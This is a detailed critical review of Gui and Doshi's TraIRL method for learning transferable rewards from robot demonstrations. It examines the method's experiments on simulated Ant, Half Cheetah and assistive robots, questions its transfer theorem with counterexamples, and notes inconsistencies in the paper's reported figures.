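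Real training starts further from the expert's behavior. An untrained ant might spend 90% of its time standing still, 10% at speed 1 and none at speed 2. The covariance over its own states then changes the three rewards by −0.09, +0.09 and 0, so the reward for speed 2 stays the same even though the expert spends most of its time at that speed. Ni and colleagues noticed that their formula gave little guidance when the learner was far from the expert. Their solution, which Gui and Doshi adopted, was to compute the covariance over an equal mixture of expert and learner data. Here the mixture is 50% standing still, 20% speed 1 and 30% speed 2, with an average score of 0.8, so the rewards change by −0.40, +0.04 and +0.36. The mixture biases the gradient, but the bias disappears as the learner's density approaches the expert's.

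TraIRL differs from f-IRL in another way that is harder to justify. Ni and colleagues compute the covariance between totals over whole trajectories, as did Gui and Doshi in an earlier version of their paper. The December version computes it over single states. Both rules give the same result in the speed example, because each choice is independent of the others, but they can disagree when one state leads to another.

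Suppose the learner follows two routes equally often. On one it crouches, which scores 0, and then leaps, which scores 3. On the other it jogs for two steps, each scoring 1. The crouching route totals 3, above the average route total of 2.5, so the trajectory rule raises the reward for both crouching and leaping. If each state is instead compared with the average state score of 1.25, the reward for crouching falls because its score of 0 is below that average.

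The published derivation turns one rule into the other by dropping the products between different time steps. This is valid only if states at different times are uncorrelated, which is false for a running robot. The simpler rule may still work because it raises the reward where the critic's score is high, and a policy that maximizes long-term reward can still crouch for little reward in order to leap. But the rule is no longer gradient descent on the 1-Wasserstein distance, so f-IRL's derivation does not show that the densities will converge.

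### The training loop

Each source has its own learner policy, because each body needs different torques, but all the policies train on the same reward. One round of training has three steps:

1. Run each policy in its own source instance and add the visited states to a buffer that also holds the expert trajectories.
2. Draw trajectories from the buffer at random, and use them to make ten updates each to the autoencoder, the critic and the reward network.
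3. Improve each policy with SAC on the updated reward.

Training stops when the policies have not improved for a set number of steps. The encoder and the reward network are then transferred to the target instance, where a new policy trains on R(φ(s)). The decoders, the critic and the source policies are no longer needed.

The buffer keeps trajectories from earlier policies, so a batch mixes data from past policies, whereas the covariance formula assumes the data come from the current soft-optimal one. Such shortcuts are common because training every policy to convergence after each reward change would take too long. They also keep computing needs low, and Gui and Doshi ran all their experiments on one desktop computer with a consumer graphics card.

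### Why the reward has a network of its own

The critic gives high scores to expert states, but those scores depend on the current learner, which makes the critic unsuitable as the reward. Once the learner's density matches the expert's, every scoring function gives the two the same average score, so a critic that scores all states equally does as well as any other. The reward network accumulates the small corrections from every round and keeps them even after the critic's scores become constant. In the speed example, it ends with the differences of 1.10 and 0.69, which are enough to train a new policy from scratch.

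*Learning Multi-Task Transferable Rewards via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yoo and Seo, 2022) extends adversarial IRL (AIRL) to tasks made up of several sub-tasks. As in AIRL, the reward is part of the discriminator, the network that distinguishes the expert's behavior from the learner's. The discriminator's output is exp(f)/(exp(f) + π), where f is the reward plus a shaping term and π is the probability that the current policy gives to the action. The reward can be extracted after training, but throughout training it must also serve as part of a classifier.

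Gui and Doshi tested whether the separate network matters by using the abstraction inside two other methods, AIRL and successor feature matching (SFM). SFM predicts the discounted sum of features a policy will encounter and brings the learner's sum closer to the expert's. The table gives returns for the Ant under the true reward.

| Method | Source, legs 1 and 2 disabled | Source, legs 0 and 3 disabled | Target, legs 1 and 3 disabled | Target, legs 0 and 2 disabled |
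|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL with the abstraction | 2,580 | 2,967 | 2,272 | 2,766 |
| SFM with the abstraction | 3,003 | 2,851 | 72 | 53 |
| TraIRL | 2,714 | 2,937 | 2,918 | 3,157 |
| Expert | 3,312 | 3,304 | 3,369 | 3,591 |

Gui and Doshi conclude that the other two methods fit the sources better than TraIRL but fail to transfer, which the figures only partly support. Each of the two scores higher than TraIRL on one source and lower on the other. AIRL's average return falls by only about 9% from the sources to the targets, where it reaches 67% and 77% of the expert's return, against 87% and 88% for TraIRL. AIRL-ME, a multi-environment version of AIRL without abstraction, scored 2,098 and 2,190 on the same targets. The separate reward network therefore seems to help, and the abstraction may help somewhat even without that network.

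The collapse of SFM is less informative because its predictions of future features depend on the policy and the dynamics, and Gui and Doshi did not retrain them in the targets. The returns of 72 and 53 reflect these outdated predictions and are little evidence about the quality of the features.

Gui and Doshi attribute TraIRL's advantage to the reward network distilling the critic, which means learning a simpler function with similar outputs. The reward network is smaller, with two layers of 16 units against the critic's two layers of 32. But they did not vary its size or try the critic itself as the reward, so their explanation remains a conjecture.

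The method also changed between versions of the paper. In the January 2025 version, Gui and Doshi used the features only in the critic and gave the reward network the full state, so the reward could still depend on leg angles. They also converted the critic's score into a density ratio with the formula D/(1 − D), which is correct for a classifier that outputs probabilities but not for a Wasserstein critic, whose scores can be any number. The later versions use the score directly, and by December the reward depended only on z.

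Most of the reported returns stayed the same when the method changed. TraIRL's figures for the two source ants and for the target with legs 1 and 3 disabled are identical to the second decimal place in the January and December versions. The December version describes the 1-Wasserstein distance in its method section but gives reverse KL divergence, the measure from the January version, in its experiments. It is therefore unclear which form of the reward produced these results.

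### Removing one part at a time

Gui and Doshi also trained TraIRL with each of its three losses removed. They used Half Cheetah, with the rear leg disabled in one source, the front leg disabled in the other, and both legs working in the target.

| Version | Source, rear leg disabled | Source, front leg disabled | Target, both legs working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4,404 | 4,359 | 5,835 |
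| Without the autoencoder loss | 4,099 | 4,132 | 1,084 |
| Without the critic loss | −134 | −118 | −181 |
| Without the reward loss | −148 | −138 | −189 |

The variants in the last two rows were almost bound to fail. Without its loss, the critic gives arbitrary scores, so the reward network learns from noise. Without the reward loss, the reward network doesn't change during training. These results confirm that the parts are connected, but they don't show that this design is better than another.

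Removing the autoencoder loss lowers the source returns by only 5% to 7% but lowers the target return by more than 80%. The critic can evidently find features that separate expert from learner in both sources but do not carry over to the target, so good performance in the sources is no evidence of transfer. Rewards learned from either source alone did better than this one, with returns of more than 3,100 on the same target.

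The experiment removes reconstruction and the KL term together, so it does not show which part of the autoencoder helps. Reconstruction may stop the encoder from keeping only a few quirks of the source experts. The KL term may keep the features in a range where the reward network gives sensible outputs for new states. Removing one at a time would distinguish these explanations. The returns are averages over 10 runs of a trained policy, so their spread does not show how much the outcome would vary if the whole method were retrained. The drop from 5,835 to 1,084 is large enough that the autoencoder probably matters, but smaller differences in these experiments are less certain.

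### Settings that look best in the sources

TraIRL has several weights to choose. Gui and Doshi varied two of them, the gradient penalty λ_GP and the KL weight λ, on Half Cheetah.

| Gradient penalty | KL weight | Source, rear leg disabled | Source, front leg disabled | Target, both legs working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 4,646 | 4,602 | 3,228 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 4,499 | 4,314 | 3,989 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 4,404 | 4,359 | 5,835 |
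| 100 | 0.1 | 173 | 156 | 150 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 4,323 | 4,471 | 4,541 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 4,430 | 4,234 | 4,548 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 3,807 | 3,889 | 4,089 |

A penalty of 100 ruins training everywhere, probably because the critic uses its capacity to keep the right slope instead of telling expert from learner. The smaller values are more troubling because a penalty of 1 gives the best returns in both sources but a target return 45% below the default's. Gui and Doshi suggest that a weak penalty lets the critic's slope exceed its limit, so the critic's gap no longer estimates the 1-Wasserstein distance.

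Based on these figures, an engineer who has only the sources would choose a penalty of 1. To discover that 10 is better, they would need the true reward in the target, which they don't have. The value 10 may not have come from tuning on the target, since it is a common default for this kind of critic. But the default doesn't suit every task, since Gui and Doshi use a penalty of 0.1 for a robot that feeds a patient. The engineer could instead hold back one source, train on the others and choose the settings that transfer best to the held-back source. With two sources, that leaves only one for training.

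The target return looks just as sensitive to the KL weight in the table, where halving the default weight lowers it from 5,835 to 4,541. The default's large lead is probably an artefact. In the January version, Gui and Doshi reported a target return of 4,746 for the default, only 4% ahead of the next best setting, with the same source returns and the same results for the other KL weights. By December the default's target return had risen to 5,835 and the expert's had fallen from 7,590 to 6,420, so the experiment must have changed in some way. The December text still gives the old figure of 4,746 just below the table with the new one. The safest reading is that KL weights between 0.05 and 0.25 work about equally well and that 0.5 is too strong. The conclusions about the autoencoder and the gradient penalty still hold at the old figure, because 4,746 is far above 1,084 and 3,228.

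Gui and Doshi list imbalance between sources as one limitation. If one source is harder or its states are distributed differently, the abstraction can fit the other source better by fitting that one worse. They offer no rule for weighting the losses to prevent this.

### What the encoder kept

To find out what the features represent, Gui and Doshi changed one input at a time in sampled states. They added 1 to the input in one copy of the state and subtracted 1 in another, then encoded both copies and measured the cosine similarity of the two feature vectors. The similarity is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles, so a low value indicates that the input matters. Similarity was lowest for the torso's forward velocity in Ant and for the forward velocity of the front tip of the body in Half Cheetah.

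This is reasonable evidence that the encoder kept speed, but weaker evidence that it dropped the rest. A change of 1 means one metre per second for a velocity and one radian, or 57 degrees, for a joint angle, and these do not disturb a running robot equally. Cosine similarity also ignores vector length, so it does not detect an input that only scales the feature vector. The test also leaves out the reward network, which may ignore some features and amplify others.

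A plot of sampled states shows a similar pattern. It uses t-SNE, which arranges points with many dimensions on a plane so that near neighbours stay close together. Full states from the two sources form separate clusters, but on the learned features the sources overlap and the expert's states are separate from the learner's. But all the plotted states come from instances the encoder trained on, so the plot doesn't show where a new robot's states would fall.

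If the encoder mainly kept speed, these tasks are a fairly easy test. The true reward for both robots is largely forward speed, with a penalty for large torques and, for the Ant, a bonus for staying upright. The feature TraIRL had to discover was therefore already one of its inputs, and the reward is nearly linear in that input. Running f-IRL on forward speed alone would show whether the Ant's other 15 features contribute anything.

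Using speed as the feature also makes transfer easier when the target differs from the sources. Matching a density teaches the learner to run as fast as the source experts, but doesn't teach it about higher speeds. Half Cheetah with both legs working can run faster than either disabled version, and with the transferred reward it achieved a higher return than either source expert. The new policy therefore probably reached speeds that were not in any demonstration. This works if the reward rises with speed, or at least doesn't fall, beyond the range of the data. The same extrapolation could easily go wrong for a preference with an optimum in the middle, such as following a person at a distance of two metres.

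The running instances also share the same goal, which is to run forward. *ConTraIRL* (Gui, Doshi and Banerjee, 2026) describes TraIRL as learning a single shared abstraction that does not separate the effects of dynamics and goals, and instances with the same goal cannot expose that weakness. The feeding robot is a better test because its task depends on the distance between the spoon and the patient's mouth, which is determined by several inputs at once. TraIRL compresses that robot's state to just four features, but the perturbation analysis covers only the two runners.

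## Training a policy in the unseen instance

To use the learned reward in a target instance, Gui and Doshi freeze TraIRL's encoder and reward network and train a policy from scratch with SAC. At each step, the robot acts and the simulator returns the new state. The encoder turns that state into features, and the reward network turns the features into a number that replaces the environment's reward.

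This training does not use the true reward. Gui and Doshi use it afterwards to score the policy over ten episodes, or complete runs, and compare the average with the return of an expert trained on the true reward in the same instance. The new policy still has to train in the target instance. For a robot that feeds patients, this means having a simulator of the new patient or tolerating many failed attempts.

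### Running with other legs disabled

Gui and Doshi compare TraIRL with three methods that also learn from several source instances but have no abstraction:

- AIRL-ME extends AIRL by learning one reward for all the sources, with a separate shaping term for each.
- RIME trains a policy to match the experts' behaviour under several dynamics at once.
- I2L splits imitation into two alternating problems, linked by an intermediate policy, so that the learner and the expert can have different dynamics.

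The table gives returns under the true reward in the targets. Each method learned from two sources. For Half Cheetah, one source had the rear leg disabled and the other had the front leg disabled. For Ant, one had legs 1 and 2 disabled and the other had legs 0 and 3 disabled.

| Method | Half Cheetah, both legs working | Ant, legs 1 and 3 disabled | Ant, legs 0 and 2 disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL-ME | 3,726 | 2,098 | 2,190 |
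| RIME | 4,061 | 2,191 | 2,188 |
| I2L | 4,513 | 2,585 | 2,618 |
| TraIRL | 5,835 | 2,918 | 3,157 |
| Expert | 6,420 | 3,369 | 3,591 |

TraIRL reached 91% of the expert's return on the Half Cheetah and about 87% on the two ants. I2L, the best of the other methods, reached between 70% and 77%.

The abstraction may not account for the whole gap. RIME and I2L are imitation methods, designed to produce a policy rather than a reusable reward, and Gui and Doshi say only that they followed a "similar procedure" with them. They also ran both methods with default settings and trained the policies with PPO rather than SAC. In later tests by Gui and colleagues, where the goal also changed and every method used the same SAC algorithm and tuning budget, RIME scored higher than TraIRL.

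The February 2025 version of the paper tests the abstraction more closely. In it, Gui and Doshi ran f-IRL, which is essentially TraIRL without the abstraction, on the full states of both sources. On the ant with legs 1 and 3 disabled, f-IRL scored 1,598 against TraIRL's 2,918. But it had scored only 1,146 on one of its own source ants, so much of the failure came before any transfer. On the Half Cheetah, f-IRL's returns were 3,253 and 3,523 in the sources and 3,582 in the target. Its source returns were lower than TraIRL's, but its performance did not drop in the target.

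None of the transferred rewards produced a policy as good as the expert. In the same version, Gui and Doshi attribute the Half Cheetah's shortfall to the learned reward, which they say focuses on the torso and does not encourage coordinated leg movement. This explanation is unconvincing, because the true reward is mostly forward speed and has no term for coordination either, yet SAC finds a fast gait with it.

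A likelier cause is that the learned reward levels off at high speeds. The reward network ends in a tanh function, which keeps the reward between −1 and 1. Raising the function's input from 1 to 2 adds 0.20 to the reward, but raising it from 2 to 3 adds only 0.03. If the source experts' speeds lie on the flat part of the curve, a healthy robot earns almost no extra reward by running faster than they did.

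In a larger experiment, Gui and Doshi used ten source ants, covering every way to disable two or three of the four legs. The five targets had at most one leg disabled, so they were all more capable than the sources.

| Target ant | AIRL-ME | RIME | I2L | TraIRL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg 0 disabled | 2,413 | 2,675 | 2,752 | 3,241 | 3,619 |
| Leg 1 disabled | 2,395 | 2,659 | 2,736 | 3,238 | 3,551 |
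| Leg 2 disabled | 2,368 | 2,622 | 2,701 | 3,218 | 3,441 |
| Leg 3 disabled | 2,402 | 2,671 | 2,750 | 3,276 | 3,585 |
| All legs working | 2,680 | 2,946 | 3,029 | 3,547 | 4,092 |

TraIRL reached 87% to 94% of the expert's return in these targets, and I2L reached 74% to 79%. The methods were much closer in the sources, where TraIRL had the highest return in only six of the ten. TraIRL's lowest percentage in the targets came on the intact ant, whose expert outperforms the source experts by the most. A reward that levels off would produce this result, although one case is weak evidence. Transfer to more capable targets is also easier than transfer to less capable ones. When the target ant's only working leg was one that no source ant could use, TraIRL and all three baselines failed.

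The ten-source comparison may unfairly favour TraIRL. Two of the ten source ants also appear in the two-source experiment. TraIRL's returns on these ants differ between the two experiments, as expected after retraining on more sources, but the average returns of AIRL-ME and I2L are identical to the second decimal place. Gui and Doshi probably did not retrain AIRL-ME and I2L for the larger experiment, in which case TraIRL learned from eight more sources than the other two methods.

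### From feeding to scratching an itch

Gui and Doshi also tested TraIRL on a change of task in Assistive Gym, a simulator of robots that help people with daily activities. In both source instances, a robot arm brings a spoon of food to a disabled person's mouth. The person stays still in one and has tremors that move the mouth in the other. In the target instance, the same arm must scratch an itch on the person's forearm.

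The learned reward did not work by itself. The policy trained on it scored −20.1 under the true reward for scratching, no better than the −19.6 from I2L's reward, while the expert scored −1.2. Gui and Doshi then added a bonus for reaching the goal:

R̂(s) = R(φ(s)) + c · 1(s ∈ G)

Here G is the set of goal states, 1(s ∈ G) equals 1 in those states and 0 elsewhere, and c is a positive constant. With this bonus, TraIRL scored −3.8, I2L −10.1, RIME −11.6 and AIRL-ME −17.3.

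Gui and Doshi call the bonus "reward shaping," but unlike potential shaping, it is meant to change what the robot does. Somebody must also specify G, which requires knowing where the itch is and what counts as scratching it, and demonstrations of feeding provide neither.

So the abstraction did not carry the goal to the new task, but it may have carried a preference for moving the end of the arm precisely towards a chosen place on a person. That would explain why the same bonus for reaching the goal improved TraIRL's return by 16.3 points and I2L's by only 9.5. The bonus gives no guidance until the robot first reaches the goal, and a reward that brings the arm close makes that first success more likely.

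The experiment did not test a policy trained on the bonus alone, so it does not show whether the learned reward helped. If such a policy also scored about −4, the learned reward would have contributed nothing, and I2L's reward would have hindered training. Gui and Doshi also report returns but no success rates, so it is unclear how often the robot scratched the itch.

They attribute the failure without the bonus to the different goal states in the two tasks. The feeding demonstrations end at a mouth, so the learned reward may well be uninformative around a forearm. In the experiment by Szot and colleagues, AIRL's X-shaped reward was similarly uninformative away from the demonstrated paths.

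Gui and Doshi also report a correlation of 0.86 between the learned and the true reward in the scratching task, and conclude that the learned reward approximates the true one well. A straight-line relationship thus accounts for about 73% of the variation across the sampled states. This is some evidence that the two rewards rise and fall together, but a policy that optimises the learned reward can still perform poorly on the true one.

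Suppose the arm's distance from the itch ranges from 0 to 10 centimetres, with each whole number equally common in the sample. The true reward is minus the distance. The learned reward is highest at 2 centimetres and falls by 1 for each centimetre in either direction. The two rewards have a correlation of 0.93, yet the best policy under the learned reward holds the arm 2 centimetres from the itch and never touches it. A bonus for touching would correct this mistake. The reported figures are consistent with an error of this kind but do not establish it.

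The correlation also depends on which states are in the sample, and a sample with many states far from the person could hide an error close to the itch. In the January version, Gui and Doshi give a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁵⁵, which corresponds to roughly 540 states. Successive states in a run are very similar, so the correlation is less certain than it would be with 540 independent states. The score of −20.1 measures more directly than the correlation how useful the reward is for training.

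A second experiment in Assistive Gym used eight sources, which combined two tasks (feeding and scratching), two kinds of patient (still and trembling) and two conditions of the robot's wrist joint (working and disabled). In the four targets, the robot had to give the patient a drink.

| Target: giving a drink | AIRL-ME | RIME | I2L | TraIRL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still patient, elbow working | 12.4 | 18.9 | 20.7 | 29.8 | 35.7 |
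| Trembling patient, elbow working | 11.2 | 17.5 | 24.4 | 27.2 | 30.5 |
| Still patient, elbow disabled | 10.9 | 16.8 | 22.8 | 26.7 | 28.2 |
| Trembling patient, elbow disabled | 11.3 | 17.2 | 20.1 | 25.0 | 25.7 |

TraIRL reached between 83% and 97% of the expert's return. Returns in these tasks vary a lot between episodes, so if each average comes from ten episodes, as in the main experiments, a lead over I2L of less than about 4 or 5 points could be chance. The lead is clear in the first row, borderline in the last, and could be chance in the other two.

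Drinking is also closer to feeding than scratching is, since drinking and feeding both end with an object at the person's mouth. Gui and Doshi discuss the goal bonus only for scratching, and it is unclear whether the drinking runs used one. If they did not, the drinking results support the abstraction more strongly than the scratching results do, because the learned reward alone would have guided the robot through a new task.

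### From a four-legged robot to a two-legged one

In their most ambitious transfer, Gui and Doshi apply the reward learned on the Ant to the Half Cheetah. The Ant's encoder takes 27 state variables, while the Half Cheetah has 17. Both sets consist mostly of joint angles and velocities, but the ranges of these values are quite different for the two robots. The Half Cheetah therefore needs its own encoder, which has to produce the features that the Ant's reward network takes as input.

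The new encoder trains together with a new decoder and a new policy, while the critic and the reward network from the Ant stay fixed. In the first version of the experiment, the learner also has one expert trajectory from the Half Cheetah. The encoder has three losses to reduce. One is the autoencoder loss from the source training. Another comes from the Ant's critic, and is low when the Half Cheetah expert's features get high scores and the learner's get low ones. The third, the cycle loss, compares two sets of features:

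1. The new encoder turns a Half Cheetah state into features z.
2. A decoder from the Ant turns z into an ant state.
3. The Ant's encoder turns this ant state back into features ẑ.
4. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of z and ẑ.

A low cycle loss means that an ant state could also have produced the Half Cheetah's features, which keeps the reward network on familiar inputs. The cycle loss cannot on its own align the meaning of the features across the two robots, though Gui and Doshi say that it aligns them. An encoder could give a fast Half Cheetah the features of a slow ant, and a slow one the features of a fast ant, and have an equally low cycle loss, because the comparison starts from z and does not include the robots' speeds. The critic's loss excludes this encoder, but only because the demonstration shows a Half Cheetah expert running fast.

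The resulting policy scored 5,379, or 84% of the expert's return. Most of this performance may come from the demonstration rather than from the reward learned on the Ant. Ni and colleagues had already matched the expert on a standard Half Cheetah with a reward learned from a single trajectory, without any Ant data. Gui and Doshi report no baseline for this transfer. Running f-IRL on the same demonstration, or repeating the procedure with an untrained reward network, would show whether the Ant's reward contributed anything.

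The second version uses no demonstration and scored 4,822, or 75% of the expert's return. Gui and Doshi take states from the learner's own slow runs, overwrite the forward speed with a high value, and use the altered states as if they came from an expert. They adapted this from hindsight experience replay, in which a learner learns from failed runs by treating the states it reached as the goal.

They call this zero-shot transfer, meaning transfer with no examples from the target. But whoever overwrites the speed has to know that higher speed is better, which is nearly the whole true reward for the Half Cheetah. An engineer who knew this could reward forward speed directly and would not need the ants. The procedure would be more useful for a task where part of the goal is easy to state and the rest has to come from the source experts, but Gui and Doshi did not test such a task.

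### How reliable the figures are

TraIRL has its largest lead over the other methods trained on the same sources in Half Cheetah, where its return is 5,835. This is also the least certain figure, because earlier versions of the paper gave 4,746, which reduces TraIRL's lead over I2L from 29% to 5%. Those versions also gave the expert's return as 7,590, so TraIRL reached 63% of the expert's return in them, rather than 91%.

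I2L's return of 4,513 stayed the same to the second decimal place, while TraIRL's and the expert's returns changed. This would be very unlikely if Gui and Doshi had rerun I2L under new conditions, so the table may compare a new TraIRL result with an old I2L result. The sensitivity tests support this, because the settings closest to TraIRL's default did about as well as I2L or worse.

For the ant with legs 1 and 3 disabled, only the expert's return changed, from 5,554 in January to 3,369 in February. The later figure is far more plausible, because experts on the other ants with two disabled legs score between 3,068 and 3,591, and even the expert on the intact ant scores only 4,092. The correct result is therefore probably 87%, rather than the 53% that the January figures would give.

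The returns that stayed identical between versions are harder to explain, because Gui and Doshi averaged over 25 episodes in February and ten in December. The December version also reports the same TraIRL return, 2,936.52, on the ant with legs 0 and 3 disabled whether the other source ant has legs 1 and 2 disabled or legs 0 and 1 disabled. Different pairs of sources should produce different encoders and rewards, and so slightly different returns. Gui and Doshi may have copied some entries from one table to another. These repeated returns make small differences between methods untrustworthy, but they don't show that the main results are wrong.

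The paper reports that TraIRL's lead over I2L in the running targets is significant at the 1% level. If the test, like the reported spreads, is computed over episodes, it shows only that one trained policy is better than another, not that TraIRL would lead again after retraining.

In a later paper, Gui and colleagues from the same group partly fill this gap by testing TraIRL again on four simulated robots, with a fixed goal, changing dynamics and 25 random seeds. It reached between 96% and 98% of the expert's return, with little variation. However, their standard set-up gives every method 20% of the states from one expert trajectory in the target. Those states show the learner roughly where an expert in the target goes, information that TraIRL was originally meant to do without. They describe transfer without these states as outside the scope of their work. When they removed the states in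 a test where the goal also changed, every method's return fell to 6% of the expert's or less. The new results therefore support TraIRL as a method that needs a little data from the target, but neither strengthen nor weaken the original claim about unseen instances.

These experiments all come from one research group and took place in simulators, where the state is known exactly and a robot can fall thousands of times without damage. Other groups work on the same problem with different methods. Villin and colleagues, for example, choose the dynamics in which to observe the expert. No independent replication of TraIRL or public review of the paper seems to have appeared by December 2026. The February version included a promise to release the code once the paper was accepted, but the December version's reproducibility statement lists the settings and does not mention code.

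## The published guarantees for transfer, and what they leave out

Experiments can cover only a few target instances, so a proof that a learned reward transfers would be valuable. Gui and Doshi give such a proof for TraIRL and support it with measurements of how close their instances are. The proof is correct, but it does not cover the policy an engineer would train in the target.

### Two experts and one learner

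The theorem compares three state densities, all on the abstract states:

- E_T, the density of an expert in the target
- E_S, the density of the expert in a source
- L_S, the density of a policy trained on the learned reward in that source

Gui and Doshi call a reward transferable if W(E_T, L_S) ≤ ε, where W is the 1-Wasserstein distance and ε is a small positive number. Their Theorem 2 states that a reward is transferable if, for every source,

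W(E_T, E_S) ≤ αε and W(L_S, E_S) ≤ (1 − α)ε

for some α between 0 and 1, which only divides the allowance ε between the two distances. In words, if the experts in the source and the target visit similar abstract states, and the learner in the source matches the source expert, then the learner in the source is also close to the target expert.

The proof is the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route:

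W(E_T, L_S) ≤ W(E_T, E_S) + W(E_S, L_S) ≤ αε + (1 − α)ε = ε

In the earlier speed example, the two experts were 0.2 apart, and after one update the learner was 0.28 from the source expert. The learner must therefore be within 0.48 of the target expert, but the actual distance is 0.08.

Gui and Doshi add that the reward then enables "effective policy learning" in the target, but this does not follow. The policy trained in the target has its own density, L_T, which appears in neither the definition nor the theorem. The learned reward enters only through L_S, so the theorem does not constrain the reward's effect under the target's dynamics. Under an abstraction that maps every state to one point, every reward would therefore count as transferable.

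### A reward that meets both conditions and fails

The following counterexample does not come from the literature. An agent starts in a room with two doors. In the source task, both doors lead to the goal. In the target task, the left door leads to the goal and the right door leads to a dead end. After going through a door, the agent stays where it arrives. The true reward is 1 per step at the goal and 0 elsewhere, and γ is 0.9. In feature space, the starting room, the goal and the dead end are each at a distance of 1 from the other two.

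A learned reward that is the same everywhere satisfies both conditions of Theorem 2 with an ε of 0.001. In the source, every policy spends 10% of its discounted time in the first room and 90% at the goal, so the learner matches the expert exactly. In the target, a soft-optimal expert picks the wrong door about once in 8,000 attempts, so the two experts are about 0.0001 apart. But the constant reward gives both doors the same value, so a policy trained on it in the target reaches the goal half the time and earns 4.5 on average, while the expert earns 9.

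Training would not correct this reward. The learner matches the expert in the source, so the critic gives the reward network no useful signal, and the network keeps roughly its initial values. Those values might even favour the dead end. A reward of 10 for the dead end and 0 elsewhere also meets both conditions, and a policy trained on it would almost never reach the goal. A second source in which only one door led to the goal would rule out both rewards, because a learner there would no longer match the expert, but Theorem 2 does not require such a source.

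*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives a related example with two states and two actions. The true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. The actions have no effect on the next state in one source and only a slight effect in the other, so both experts are almost optimal even for the true reward multiplied by −1. In a new instance where the actions matter, a policy trained on this negated reward falls about 4.81 short of the best return, where rewards alone total at most 10. Someone who knew both experts' policies exactly could identify the reward from these two sources, but a small error in that knowledge is enough to prevent this.

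Their definition of transfer avoids the gap in Gui and Doshi's. They call a reward ε-transferable to a set of instances if a policy trained on the learned reward loses at most ε under the true reward in every instance. The constant reward fails this test in the target with two doors, where the loss is 4.5.

A definition based on densities could also work if it used L_T in place of L_S. Suppose the true reward changes by at most K when the features move by a distance of 1. If W(E_T, L_T) ≤ ε, the two policies' average rewards per step differ by at most Kε, so their returns differ by at most Kε/(1 − γ). In the example with two doors, K is 1 and the distance from L_T to E_T is 0.45, so the bound equals the actual loss of 4.5. Proving that L_T is close to E_T is difficult without demonstrations from the target. In the ConTraIRL paper, Gui and colleagues prove that the target policy matches the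 experts' average features, but they assume that the features are perfectly invariant and that a matching policy exists.

### Measuring the distance between experts

To check how close the experts are, an engineer would need an expert in the target, which they would not normally have. Gui and Doshi trained one to obtain the Ant distances quoted earlier. The table gives all the distances they measured, including those for the Half Cheetah. The full states and the features have different scales, so the last two columns divide each source-to-target distance by the distance between the two sources in the same space.

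| Experts compared | Distance, full states | Distance, features | Ratio, full states | Ratio, features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah: the two sources | 1.37 | 0.36 | – | – |
| Half Cheetah: rear leg disabled, and target | 2.83 | 0.62 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Half Cheetah: front leg disabled, and target | 2.10 | 0.55 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Ant: the two sources | 1.78 | 0.33 | – | – |
| Ant: legs 1 and 2 disabled, and target with 1 and 3 | 2.82 | 0.71 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
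| Ant: legs 1 and 2 disabled, and target with 0 and 2 | 2.97 | 0.79 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Ant: legs 0 and 3 disabled, and target with 1 and 3 | 3.00 | 0.81 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| Ant: legs 0 and 3 disabled, and target with 0 and 2 | 2.89 | 0.75 | 1.6 | 2.3 |

The ratio falls for one of the six pairs, stays the same for another and rises for all four pairs of ants. On the Ant, the features bring the two sources together more than they bring the target towards either source, as one would expect if the encoder had partly adapted to the instances it trained on. The rewards still transferred well to both target ants, so a higher ratio does not rule out transfer.

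The estimates may also be too low for the targets, because Gui and Doshi used a critic trained on expert trajectories from the two sources. Unless they retrained it for each pair, it may have missed differences that appear only in the target.

It would be more useful to compare these distances with the distance between the expert and a poor policy in the same instance. If an ant that barely moves were also about 0.7 from the expert on the features, a distance of 0.71 between the source and the target would not show that they are similar. Gui and Doshi report distances only between experts, so the figures also don't show how well the learners met the theorem's condition on them.

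### A leg that never worked in the sources

Gui and Doshi also tested a case designed to violate the requirement that the experts be close. One source ant had legs 0 and 1 disabled, and the other had legs 0 and 3 disabled. In the target, only leg 0 worked. TraIRL's reward produced a return of 152, compared with 1,655 for the expert. AIRL-ME scored 169, I2L 150 and RIME 131, so the abstraction gave no advantage in this case.

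The encoder must have responded to the legs as well as the torso's speed. If its features had recorded only that speed, the reward would have transferred better, whichever leg pushed the ant along. A likely reason for the failure is that leg 0 hardly moved by itself in either source, so the encoder learned little about how to treat that leg's joint angles and velocities. When the leg began to swing in the target, those inputs could have shifted the features in arbitrary ways. In the main experiment, by contrast, every leg worked in one of the two sources.

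Gui and Doshi call the result direct support for Theorem 2, because the shift in the target's abstract states violates the theorem's assumption. But the theorem gives only sufficient conditions for their notion of transfer, so it implies nothing about cases where those conditions don't hold. Gui and Doshi also do not report the distance between the experts in this case. A figure well above 0.8 would at least have shown that the distance can indicate a failure.

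One demonstration from the target raised the return to 1,397, or 84% of the expert's. Gui and Doshi trained a new encoder and left the reward network unchanged, as in their transfer between the Ant and the Half Cheetah. The improvement suggests that the problem was in the old encoder and that the reward network was still usable. But the demonstration itself may account for most of the improvement, since f-IRL reached 82% of the expert's return on a standard Ant from a single trajectory and no other instances. A single demonstration in the target was about as useful as having the target among the sources, since TraIRL scored 1,362 on the same one-legged ant when it was one of the sources in the ten-source experiment.

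### When a state-only reward must be the true one

Fu and colleagues proved theorems about the policy trained in the target. They call a learned reward disentangled from a set of dynamics if it has the same optimal policy as the true reward under all of them. Their main theorem assumes that the learned and true rewards depend only on the state and lead to the same soft-optimal policy in the source. If the source's dynamics also meet a condition on how its states connect, the learned reward equals the true one plus a constant, so it is disentangled from all dynamics.

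The proof begins with the fact that two rewards r and r′ share a soft-optimal policy only if their action values differ by some function f of the state. Writing out these values gives

r′(s) = r(s) + γ · E[f(s′) | s, a] − f(s)

Neither reward depends on the action, so the expected value of f in the next state must be the same for every action. With deterministic dynamics, each action leads to one state, so f must have the same value at all the states the agent can reach from s in one step.

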